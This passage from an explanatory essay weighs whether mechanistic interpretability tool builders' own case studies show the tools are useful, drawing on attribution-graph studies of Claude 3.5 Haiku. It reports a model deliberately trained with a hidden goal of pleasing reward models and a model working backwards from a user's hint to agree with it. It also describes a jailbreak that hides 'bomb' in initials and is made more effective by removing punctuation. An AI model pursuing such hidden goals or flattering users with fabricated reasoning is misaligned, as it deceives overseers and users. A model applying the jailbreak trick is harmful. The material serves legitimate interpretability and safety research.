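# Case studies by tool builders as evidence that mechanistic interpretability is useful

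## What is a researcher-as-user case study, and what is it said to show?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, by examining its internal parts and activity. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini. Developers create such a model by running an automatic training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, rather than by writing its rules by hand. They can read every one of these numbers but mostly cannot explain how the model works, so interpretability researchers build tools to help explain it.

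In a researcher-as-user case study, a team builds a tool for looking inside a model, uses it on that model, and presents what it finds as a reason to value the tool. The team that built the tool therefore also judges the result. Much of the evidence that mechanistic interpretability tools are useful comes from case studies of this kind.

The people who build a tool and the people who use it can be exactly the same. On March 27, 2025, the AI company Anthropic published two papers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) described a method for tracing the steps between a model's input and its output, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's own models. Both papers list the same 27 people, in a different order. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that turns a model's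 internal activity into readable English. The announcement opened with examples of how the company's researchers had already used it. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages for no obvious reason, and the tool helped the researchers find the training data responsible.

### Activations, features, circuits and interventions

A language model converts words into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists through a series of layers, and converts the result back into words. The intermediate numbers are called the model's activations. In a toy model with three neurons, the activations at one word might be [0.8, 0, 0.4], meaning the first neuron is strongly active, the second is inactive, and the third is weakly active. Real models have thousands of activations per layer at every word.

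Researchers first hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but most neurons don't. Astral Codex Ten's guide for lay readers, *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, gives a simplified example of what happens instead, in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Under that scheme, the list above means "chair". Using combinations lets a model represent more concepts than it has neurons, since a thousand neurons form 499,500 different pairs. A feature is a pattern of activity like this inside a model that appears to stand for a concept a person can name. One early example, from an artificially simple model with 512 neurons, seemed to stand for God. People name a feature by interpreting the texts on which it is active, and their interpretation can be wrong.

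Nobody could find all these patterns by hand, so researchers train a second network to do it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in a list of activations and re-expresses it as a few active features at a time. Written out, it approximates the activations x as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is the fixed pattern for one feature, each f is the strength of that feature at this word, and nearly all the f's are zero. Training pushes the SAE towards two goals that pull against each other: rebuilding x accurately and using few features. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave an AI system access to a tool of this kind. For each position it picked in a text, the system got back the 15 most active features, each with a short description in words.

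A circuit is a group of features and the connections through which some of them influence others. For example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports a car detector in a network that classifies photographs. The detector combines simpler features, responding to car windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. For language models, researchers often display such connections as an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt.

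A diagram like that is still a hypothesis. Researchers test it with an intervention, which means changing the model's internal activity and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features they had labelled Texas and activated ones labelled California, the model produced "Sacramento".

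### Four claims in one write-up

A successful case study can leave a reader believing several things at once, and they need quite different evidence:

1. The mechanism claim: this mechanism operates in this model on these inputs.
2. The discovery claim: the tool can reveal such mechanisms.
3. The uplift claim: researchers reach correct answers more often, or faster, with the tool than without it.
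4. The transfer claim: people other than the builders would benefit too.

The mechanism claim is about a model, and case studies can support it very well. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain neurons in their photograph classifier detect curves. They generated images that activated the neurons as strongly as possible, and the images showed curves. They drew artificial curves at many angles and found that each neuron responded only to angles near its own. When they rotated photographs, one neuron stopped responding as its neighbour started. They also set a network's weights by hand, following their account of the circuit, and the result behaved much like the original. Others can check these findings. But none of these tests involved a person working without the tools, so they cannot show that the tools improve research.

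The discovery claim requires little more. A single case in which a tool exposed a real mechanism shows that the tool can do so, though not how often it does. The one extra condition is that the team found the mechanism through the tool, rather than using the tool to illustrate what they had already worked out by other means.

A claim of uplift needs a baseline, which is how well people do the same task without the tool, given the same time and other resources. Uplift is the success rate with the tool minus the baseline success rate. Anthropic included a comparison like this alongside the success stories for its natural language autoencoders. An investigator had to uncover a hidden motivation that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. It succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with the tool and in under 3% without it, even when other interpretability tools were available. The uplift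 on that task is therefore at least 9 percentage points. The announcement gives no baseline for the story about replies in the wrong language, so readers cannot tell how long an ordinary search of the training data would have taken.

The choice of baseline matters as much as having one. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) criticize researchers' tendency to compare interpretability methods only with each other, calling it "grading on a curve". They want these methods compared with ordinary alternatives, such as rewording the prompt or training the model further on chosen examples. They also build this comparison into their definition of usefulness, counting an insight as actionable when it guides people to decisions outside interpretability research that they would not otherwise have made.

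Testing the transfer claim requires users who did not build the tool, and there are reasons not to assume the claim holds. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says that interpretability is laborious, requires careful analysis by a human specialist in each case, and has found only limited use outside research. Orgad and colleagues add that outsiders often lack the expertise and rarely adopt the methods when something simpler exists. *PatchLens* (2026) reports a trial with such users. Philosophy graduate students at a summer school tried an interpretability tool adapted for non-experts, and the researchers then compared their knowledge with that of a comparison group. The difference they found was smaller than the smallest the trial could detect, so the result settles little.

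An invented example shows that some of the claims can hold when others don't. A company's customer-service model refuses a harmless request to help plan a photo shoot at a child's birthday party. A team runs its new tool and finds that a feature the team labels "gun violence" is active on the word "shoot" and drives another feature, which the team labels "refuse". When the team suppresses the "gun violence" feature, the model helps plan the photo shoot. The same intervention works on twenty more prompts that mention photo shoots. The mechanism is real, the tool revealed it, and the team's write-up is honest.

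Now somebody runs the comparison that the team did not. They give two groups of equally skilled researchers 40 puzzling behaviours with known causes and allow an hour for each. The group with the tool explains 28, and so does the group without it, because a person who sees the refusal soon tries "photo session" in place of "photo shoot", and the refusal disappears. Engineers at another company then try the same puzzles. They explain 24 without the tool but only 18 with it, since they do not know which feature labels to distrust and spend their hour following bad ones. The uplift is zero for the researchers and minus 15 percentage points for the engineers, although every sentence of the original write-up is still true.

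Rewording prompts is also a serious alternative to interpretability tools in practice. Karvonen and colleagues describe how the model Gemma-3-27B misstated what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut the errors to 1 in 30. The researchers could therefore tell, without looking inside the model, that its answer had depended on the names and not on the arithmetic. However, this kind of explanation identifies which part of the input drives the behaviour and leaves open how the model computes its answer from that input. A researcher who wants to understand the computation may not get far with prompt edits alone, so the baseline may be close to nothing.

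A tool may also help people even though much of its output is wrong. Natural language autoencoders sometimes produce descriptions with clear errors, including details that weren't in the text the model was processing. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. If hints are quick to check, a tool whose hints are right one time in five could still save a week of work. So a mistake in a published mechanism is evidence against the tool's accuracy, but it doesn't settle whether the tool speeds up anyone's work.

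### From "Zoom In" to model biology

The form goes back to *Zoom In*, which Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published in March 2020. They proposed studying small parts of a neural network closely, down to individual neurons and weights, even if that took thousands of hours. Most interpretability work at the time aimed for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. They compared their approach to microscopy. The microscope, they say, languished as a scientific tool for around fifty years until Robert Hooke published a book of drawings of what he had seen through one, including the first picture of a cell. On this view, researchers should investigate a neural network as a biologist investigates an organism. The resulting claims are small but can be refuted, because a person who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when someone edits its weights.

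The essay contrasted this approach with two other ways of judging interpretability research. People trained in machine learning tended to want benchmarks, and people from human-computer interaction tended to want user studies. Olah and colleagues remarked that the field's standards often tested whether a method was useful, whereas they wanted to know whether researchers were learning true statements about a network. The case study therefore began as a way to establish claims about mechanisms, and the people who proposed it treated usefulness as a separate question.

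Five years later, case studies were also being used to judge the methods themselves. Lindsey and colleagues, including two of the six people who wrote *Zoom In*, argued that qualitative investigations like theirs are ultimately the best way to judge a method's value, just as a microscope's usefulness depends on the discoveries it makes possible. There is a reasonable case for not demanding measurements too early. Olah and Jermyn point out in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result, and that it took many decades to lead to quantitative tools such as counting white blood cells in cancer research.

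The microscope is a good analogy for the discovery claim but a weaker one for the uplift claim. Nobody could see a cell before the microscope, so every discovery was uplift. People who study a language model can already read what it writes, change the prompt and run it again, or look through its training data. How strongly the analogy supports the uplift claim depends on whether these simpler methods could explain the behaviour in question.

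Many researchers now call this kind of work "model biology", which means explaining particular model behaviours case by case. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind defines it as the study of the qualitative properties and factors that drive a model's behaviour, in single instances or across many. The team would like to see richer case studies, mainly for practical reasons. If a model inserts a security hole into the code of a critical monitoring system, for example, its developers need to know whether it was scheming against them, which would call for raising the alarm, or was confused, which an ordinary fix may solve. The team considers interpretability good at producing qualitative insights, including unexpected ones, and weak at producing complete or precise explanations, so it prefers questions about one incident to proofs that a whole model is safe. A correct claim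 about the mechanism behind one model's behaviour on one input can be what developers need to answer such a question.

Case studies also influence what researchers decide to work on. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda began explaining the Google DeepMind team's change of direction with case studies that had shaped his thinking. The first was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being evaluated. There is less support for the wider hope behind such decisions, that mechanistic understanding leads to safer systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, finds that many earlier studies assume this link is direct, and calls that assumption largely untested. It also asks whether people could do safety tasks, such as detecting deceptive behaviour, just as well without interpretability.

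## What did the best-known case studies do and find?

The best-known case studies of this kind are of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey and colleagues chose ten behaviours, from naming a state capital to finishing a rhyme, and tried to work out how the model produces each one. They present the results as existence proofs, which show that something occurs at least once but not how often. For several behaviours, they also report what they had expected to find, so readers can separate what the tool revealed from what its builders already knew.

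### How to build an attribution graph

Single neurons rarely stand for single concepts, so the researchers first build a more readable copy of the model. A language model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers use neurons to process the information at each position. The copy keeps the original attention layers but replaces the neurons with a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, whose parts are features.

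A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate a computation: it takes in what an MLP layer receives and predicts what that layer will put out. "Cross-layer" means that a feature at one layer can also contribute to the output of every later MLP layer. The predicted output of layer 3, for example, is

ŷ₃ = W₁₃a₁ + W₂₃a₂ + W₃₃a₃

where each a lists how active the features at one layer are, and each W holds the fixed patterns that those features write into layer 3. The researchers train the transcoder to keep ŷ close to the real output at every layer while using few features at a time. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token (a word or piece of a word).

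The copy is rough. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports an average reconstruction error of 21.7%. It also describes a test of a smaller research model's copy on words that the original predicted correctly but without great confidence, where the copy's top prediction matched the original's about half the time.

To study one prompt, the researchers correct the copy so that it gives exactly the same output as the original. They fix the attention patterns at the values the original used on that prompt, and they add "error nodes" that supply whatever the transcoder got wrong. These corrections produce a match however large the transcoder's errors are, so the match doesn't guarantee that the copy reaches its answer in the way the original does.

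With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another becomes simple arithmetic:

influence of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

A feature's total input is the sum of these influences, and the feature becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature receives 6 from a "Dallas" feature, 1.5 from a "state" feature and 0.5 from an error node, for a total of 8. Each of the three contributions is an arrow in the attribution graph.

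Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A pruning program scores each node by its influence on the output along every path and removes the lowest-scoring nodes. With the usual settings, this keeps about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

Even a well-pruned graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that the model drew on option B in a multiple-choice question but not why the model chose B. Each graph also explains only one output token, and the researchers had not scaled the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens.

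### What the researchers decide for themselves

Once someone has picked a prompt and an output token, a computer can produce the pruned graph, but a person has to turn it into an explanation.

The researchers first label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, checking which output words it promotes, and looking at its neighbours in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes began with machine-written labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

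Next they group features with related meanings into "supernodes" and draw the final diagram between these groups. The choice of groups can affect the diagram. One feature in the graph for the Dallas prompt is active on texts about landmarks in central Texas, and it also pushes the model strongly towards the word "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues put it in a group named "say Austin", because its effect on the output seemed to be what mattered in this prompt. Someone who went by the texts alone might have put it under "Texas", which would change the strength of the arrow between the two groups. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed to illustrate their claims. They did not measure the quality of the groups and left readers to judge it.

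The researchers also leave some features out of their diagrams because their role is obvious, such as those that indicate a prompt is about maths. For the Haiku study, they tagged the nodes that interested them so that an extra round of pruning would keep those nodes. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping is labour-intensive and subjective, and that it probably loses information. They settled the labels and groups before measuring the effect of any intervention, so they could not redraw a diagram to suit the results.

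### Why some of the checks are trivial

An attribution graph describes the copy of the model, so the researchers run their interventions on the original. To suppress a feature, they usually push its value below zero instead of just switching it off. In the Dallas example, they set features to minus twice their normal value.

Because a feature can write into many layers, the researchers must choose a layer where their change stops. Up to that layer, they hold the MLP outputs at their original values, apart from the change itself, and after it they let the model run freely. The change can therefore reach a second feature before the stopping point only by the direct route that the graph's arithmetic describes. In the invented example, setting "Dallas" to minus twice its value turns its contribution from 6 into −12, so the Texas feature's total falls from 8 to −10 and the feature switches off.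 The set-up allows no other result, so the match between the result and the graph is no evidence that the graph is right. Lindsey and colleagues call checks of this kind trivial.

Features after the stopping point provide a real test because the model's own neurons can respond there. A prediction can fail at these features because a mechanism missing from the graph overwhelms the effect, or because an indirect route in the graph does not exist in the original model. The researchers rely most on changes in the model's final output, which are easy to interpret and free of these complications.

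Predictions sometimes fail. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to name the sport played by "Michael Batkin", a name it doesn't recognise, and in the graph for that prompt, "unknown name" features appeared to help cause the refusal. But when the researchers activated those features on a question about Michael Jordan, the model did not refuse. They report that such failures were uncommon in their case studies. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time and compared the effects on other features with the influence scores from the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also found that discrepancies between the copy and the original build up from layer to layer, so a predicted effect many layers away is less reliable than a nearby one.

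### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku assigns "Austin" a 98% probability. The model could produce this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. Lindsey and colleagues' graph contains both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features separately activate "say a capital" features, which promote capital cities in general. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then jointly raise the probability of "Austin", partly through "say Austin" features. The shortcut connects the "Dallas" features directly to the "say Austin" features.

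Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name the wrong state capitals, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%, as one would expect from this account. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it give answers that were not capitals.

Swapping Texas for California, which makes the model answer "Sacramento", is a more demanding test. To find the California features, the researchers built a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then did the same for four other places, with these results:

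| Features that replaced "Texas" | City in the prompt they came from | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The places that are not US states needed a much stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into the mechanism the model uses for the original prompt.

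All five results are changes in the model's output, so none is trivial, and together they support the mechanism claim well. On this prompt, the rest of the model uses the Texas features to determine which capital to name. It is less clear how much of the normal answer depends on them and how much on the shortcut. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a reason for caution. It describes a toy model with a known mechanism, in which a transcoder of this type could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step routes, and reports preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. That fault would tend to hide a step like Texas rather than add a false one, so it casts more doubt on the shortcut than on the route through Texas.

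The example is weaker evidence for the discovery claim, because earlier researchers had already found evidence of two-step recall in language models, and Lindsey and colleagues began by asking whether the model took the Texas step. The graph did add details, since it was not obvious to them in advance that the mechanism would need "say a capital" features. They also point out that researchers who look only for one expected mechanism can easily miss another operating in parallel.

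### Planning a rhyme

In the poetry study, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Since a language model writes one token at a time, they expected it to improvise, looking for a word that made sense and rhymed only when it reached the end of the line. When they traced back from "rabbit", they found that features for the rhyming sound had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

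Lindsey and colleagues tested this by intervening at the line break. With the second line fixed up to "starving", the model ended it with "rabbit" 81% of the time and "habit" 19% of the time without intervention. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended the line with "habit" 95% of the time. When they replaced the rhyming sound with "ee", its most likely ending became "chimpanzee". They also suppressed both planned words, added features for "green" taken from another poem, and let the model write the whole second line. It ended 73% of these lines with "green".

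The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. Given "His hunger was", the model normally continued "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote "a powerful habit". In a test on the same couplet, adding the "green" features changed the last word only if the researchers did it at the line break.

These interventions were strong, often at least ten times a feature's normal activation, and most of them concern a single couplet. But the researchers also tested a random sample of 25 poems, adding features for either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not plan in the other half, or the transcoder may lack the features that would show it.

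This is the study's best evidence for the discovery claim, because the researchers were looking for one mechanism and found another in the graph. Previous evidence of planning in language models was limited. Other researchers had found look-ahead in a chess-playing network but no sign of it in small language models. The graph adds less, however, when a researcher already suspects the answer. Someone who thought that the model might choose its rhymes early could have trained a simple classifier to predict the last word from the activations at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler tools may be enough to test a hypothesis, but argue that coming up with the hypothesis will often be harder.

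### Working backwards from a hint

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but what they write does not always match how they reached the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round down, and told it that the user had got 4 by hand. The model cannot calculate this cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied by five and confirmed the user's answer. According to the graph, the model got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4, using the fact that its next step was to multiply by five. When the researchers replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, the model again wrote 0.8, but the graph showed it taking the square root of 64.

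The researchers confirmed the backward route by suppressing its features, which made the model less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the hint so that the user claimed to have got 1, the model gave the cosine as 0.2, and when the claimed answer was 2, it gave 0.4. In the square-root version, it gave the correct answer of 4 whatever the user claimed.

The interventions are good evidence for the mechanism. The discovery is less impressive, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge. They had "a clear guess" about the result before they analysed these prompts, they call the example somewhat artificial, and they note that it does not reproduce the harder situation of an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Changing the hint is also a black-box test, meaning one that uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Anyone who suspected that the model was copying the user could have changed the hint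 and seen the answer follow it without using a graph, though the graph also showed the steps between the hint and the answer.

### A model with a hidden goal

In the last case, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a secret goal. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, which automatically score a model's answers during training. According to these documents, reward models have odd biases, such as favouring chocolate in recipes and poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to indulge some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them. It became more likely to indulge the other biases as well, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

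Lindsey and colleagues knew all of this before they started. They trained a new transcoder, with 10 million features, on text that included the invented documents but no conversations. In ordinary text, one of its features was active almost only where the text mentioned the Oxford study or the biases. The researchers then wrote 100 short questions and statements. The feature was active in all 100 when they laid them out as conversations with an assistant, but in only 1 when they gave the same words without that layout, so the layout must account for the difference. Five related features showed the same pattern less uniformly, and were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and at most 3% of the versions without the layout.

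Suppressing this group of features weakened the biased behaviour. After a one-line poem, the probability that the model would add a verse about the poem fell from about 48% to about 12%. In another example, a user asked for the top law schools and the model followed its list with irrelevant civic advice. It recommended calling 911 in 42% of 50 samples and voting in 56%. Suppressing the features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

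The chocolate bias worked somewhat differently. When the researchers asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", and most of the influence on this answer in the graph came from features for cooking rather than the features for the judges' biases. Marks and colleagues had trained this bias directly, so the model had apparently learned to mention chocolate as a habit separate from its general aim.

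The case is strong evidence about mechanisms in this model because it has a matched control and large effects on output. Lindsey and colleagues also discovered that the features were active in every conversation, which surprised them because they had assumed the model would represent its goal only where the goal was relevant. However, they did not use the tool to find out what the goal was. They already knew which concept to look for among 10 million features, and an auditor normally wouldn't. They suggest narrowing such a search by inspecting the features tied to conversations in general. Marks and colleagues ran a better test of whether a tool can expose a goal, an auditing game in which teams searched for this model's goal without being told what it was.

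### What the researchers say about surprise and speed

Lindsey and colleagues ask whether their case studies revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed. Their "subjective answer is yes", though they note that they did not register their hypotheses in advance or make a blinded comparison. Besides the rhymes and the hidden goal, they mention addition. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates that the sum is near 92 and separately works out that it must end in 5, which together give 95. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Asking the model would therefore have misled them, which counts in favour of examining its internals.

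Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words. The model started to give instructions, then stopped itself at the beginning of its second sentence. The researchers had expected that a model would tend to carry on once it began to comply, but they had not expected features for the start of a new sentence to help it refuse. When they told the model to use no punctuation, the jailbreak became somewhat more effective. The graph had led them to a change in the prompt that they could test without the graph. This supports the discovery claim better than a tidy diagram would, although they did not test how quickly someone could have found the same trick by trial and error.

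Their argument about speed comes closest to a claim of uplift. Without a tool like theirs, they say, a researcher has to guess a mechanism and then test the guess, so the total work is roughly

number of guesses × cost of testing each one

Finding the rhyme-planning features by training classifiers could take a lot of work. Researchers might first have to suspect that the model plans, then collect many of its poems and train classifiers on them. With attribution graphs, they do most of the work at the start, when they train the transcoder, and each later investigation takes little effort. Lindsey and colleagues report that key mechanisms can stand out "to a trained eye" in under ten minutes, and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours.

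These times are impressive, but they apply only when the method works, which the researchers estimate was on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They exclude the time spent training the transcoder, and checking the result by intervention can take longer. Lindsey and colleagues also compare them with "starting a research project from scratch" rather than with a timed baseline. Their argument gives a good reason to expect uplift on questions where the right hypothesis is hard to guess, but they don't measure that uplift.

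The need for "a trained eye" also bears on the transfer claim. The researchers consider their interactive display one of their most important contributions because the raw graphs are not much use without it, but they say it is fairly complex and takes time to learn. The published graphs are also heavily pruned and already labelled. An unlabelled graph ten times the size can take one of the team's own researchers more than an hour to understand. Some specialists outside the original team can use attribution graphs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode, working with Anthropic. But the Haiku study does not test whether the graphs help people outside the team reach correct answers more often or sooner.

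Lindsey and colleagues are most cautious about safety. They hope methods like theirs will eventually help auditors detect deception or hidden goals, but they warn against overstating how ready the current method is. They write that it might "get lucky" and catch a problem, but that there is a very significant chance it would miss the computation that mattered. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the method misses 80% of dangerous mechanisms but never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous only falls to about 8%.

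## What can a few chosen successes establish?

The ten behaviours in the Claude 3.5 Haiku study went through several rounds of selection before publication. Most research works this way, but selection changes what the published cases are evidence of, and people outside the team usually can't see how much the team left out.

### Where the choices come in

A team that writes up a case study with attribution graphs makes choices at five points:

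1. **Behaviour.** The team decides what to study, such as arithmetic, rhyme or refusals.
2. **Prompt.** It picks a wording on which the model shows the behaviour clearly, perhaps after trying several.
3. **Graph.** It picks the output token to trace, and it may set aside graphs it cannot make sense of.
4. **Reading.** It decides which of the hundreds of features in the graph matter and what they mean.
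5. **Publication.** It writes up some of its investigations and leaves others in a drawer.

The team also chooses the model. Most circuit analysis covers a single model, as *Position* (2026) points out, and often a single checkpoint (a copy saved at one moment in training). A mechanism in that copy may be missing from a later copy or from another company's model.

In its public summary, Anthropic describes the Haiku study as covering "simple tasks representative of ten crucial model behaviors". Here "representative" means only that each task is an example of a behaviour. The team did not draw the tasks or the behaviours at random, so they are not representative in the statistical sense.

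Selection does less harm when it comes before the decisive test. Suppose a team tries an intervention at each of 30 layers and reports the layer with the largest effect. Even if no layer matters, random variation will make one of them look best. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes a standard of evidence for claims about how models explain themselves, warns that choosing a site by the outcome of an intervention biases the test that follows. Lindsey and colleagues tried to avoid a similar problem by running their validation experiments only after they had identified a case of interest, so their cases could still fail. This order protects each test, but to judge how often the method works, a reader also needs to know how many cases the team tried.

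### What the Haiku study discloses

Lindsey and colleagues do give some of this information. Their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and they found planned words in about half of the poems. They also call their highlighted examples "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by the limits of their tools. The bias favours mechanisms that the tools can detect, so a behaviour that depends mostly on attention, which the graphs leave unexplained, was less likely to become a case study.

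The quarter is how often the researchers felt they had learned something, which they say is difficult to quantify precisely. It isn't an accuracy rate, since researchers can be satisfied by a wrong explanation or find a correct one uninteresting. The figure for poems measures only how often one kind of feature appeared. Lindsey and colleagues add that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

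The reported quarter is a rough proportion, given without the total number of prompts. It would be a loose estimate if it came from 10 of 40 prompts, and a fairly tight one if it came from 250 of 1,000.

### Ten successes out of how many?

Suppose a team publishes ten convincing case studies. Unless it also reports its other attempts, readers can't tell whether it made 40 attempts in total or 200.

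| | 40 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Published successes | 10 | 10 |
| Success rate | 25% | 5% |
| 95% interval for the success rate | 14% to 40% | 3% to 9% |
| Average attempts per success | 4 | 20 |
| Expected false successes, if 1 attempt in 100 produces one | 0.4 | 2 |

The interval is the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For 10 successes in 40 attempts, its two ends are the values of p that solve

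|10/40 − p| = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/40)

which are about 0.14 and 0.40. So even a team that reported all 40 attempts could not tell whether its method works one time in seven or two times in five.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are a random sample of the prompts people care about. If the team picked prompts that looked promising, it has measured the success rate on promising prompts. A developer whose model has just done something alarming has to investigate that incident, even if it looks unpromising.

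If each attempt takes a day, a tool that succeeds 25% of the time gives a researcher a useful result every four working days on average, while one that succeeds 5% of the time gives one every twenty. Many people would use the first tool and abandon the second.

The last row of the table bears on whether the published mechanisms are real. Suppose one attempt in a hundred produces a convincing but false story. After 40 attempts, the team can expect 0.4 false stories, so its ten published cases are probably all sound. After 200 attempts, it can expect two, a fifth of its ten published cases. A reader should therefore trust the second set less, even if every write-up is honest and the evidence in each looks equally strong.

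Readers can't work out the number of attempts by checking the published cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes recent calls for interpretability claims that others can falsify and reproduce, but reproducing a case study would confirm only that case, without revealing the failures. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines this problem for explanations that tell people what would have changed a decision, such as the extra income that would have got them a loan. It finds that favourable selection can be impossible to distinguish from ordinary variation, even when outsiders can see much of the process. Rerunning the stated procedure doesn't reveal which alternatives someone considered and rejected, so the paper recommends setting rules before anyone generates explanations. For case studies, a team could fix its list of prompts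 in advance and report the results for all of them.

This need not cost much. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to do the labelling and grouping that people usually do by hand, at about five cents for a small graph. They first wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each question requires the model to identify a state or country before naming its capital. Their system found a group of features for the intermediate place in 97 of the 100. When they inspected the three failures, they found that the system had missed existing features in two, and that the pruned graph contained no such features in the third.

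Next they built graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had another language model rate how interesting each graph was, and read the top ten themselves, two of which seemed interesting. In one, Gemma completed "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active, although the text doesn't mention water. When the researchers had the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it already represented the river before it produced the word "River".

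That graph would make an elegant case study on its own, but knowing that it was one of two finds from 1,000 graphs gives a better idea of what exploring with this system is like. The success rate isn't 2 in 1,000, because nobody read 990 of the graphs and some of those may also have been interesting. The 97% from one task also doesn't apply to the other, because the researchers knew which step to look for in the first task and were hoping to be surprised in the second.

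### Casper's objection

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, thinks that chosen examples harm the wider field as well as the papers that contain them. If researchers judge methods by their best examples, the field will drift towards methods that perform well in the best case, whereas people who want reliable tools should care about the average or worst case.

In a hypothetical comparison, tool A gives brilliant explanations on 10 prompts out of 100 and nothing usable on the rest, while tool B gives correct but unexciting explanations on 60. A paper that presents each tool's ten best results would make A look better, which could lead other teams to copy it. But an auditor who has to explain one particular incident would have a 10% chance of getting a usable explanation from A and a 60% chance from B.

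The history of feature visualisation, which generates images that strongly activate a chosen neuron, gives the worry some support. Some of the published images show recognisable things, such as whiskers. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, point out that without cherry-picking, the images are often abstract and strange, and it is hard to say what concept they show. They see a pattern of techniques that caused excitement and then disappointed, and they want the field to receive fewer resources. Casper, whose conclusion is milder, supports exploratory work and accepts that a good example helps readers form an intuition, but wants researchers to say plainly when their work is exploratory and to test more of their methods on practical tasks.

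Disclosure doesn't fully answer this objection. A reader of the Haiku study may well remember the starving rabbit and forget the three-quarters of prompts on which the method gave no satisfying insight. But the objection is also about incentives, and its strength depends on what else researchers use to judge a method. If they had a trustworthy measure of average performance, they could rank tools A and B correctly whatever examples the papers showed. Defenders of case studies doubt that interpretability has such a measure yet.

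### The case for looking before measuring

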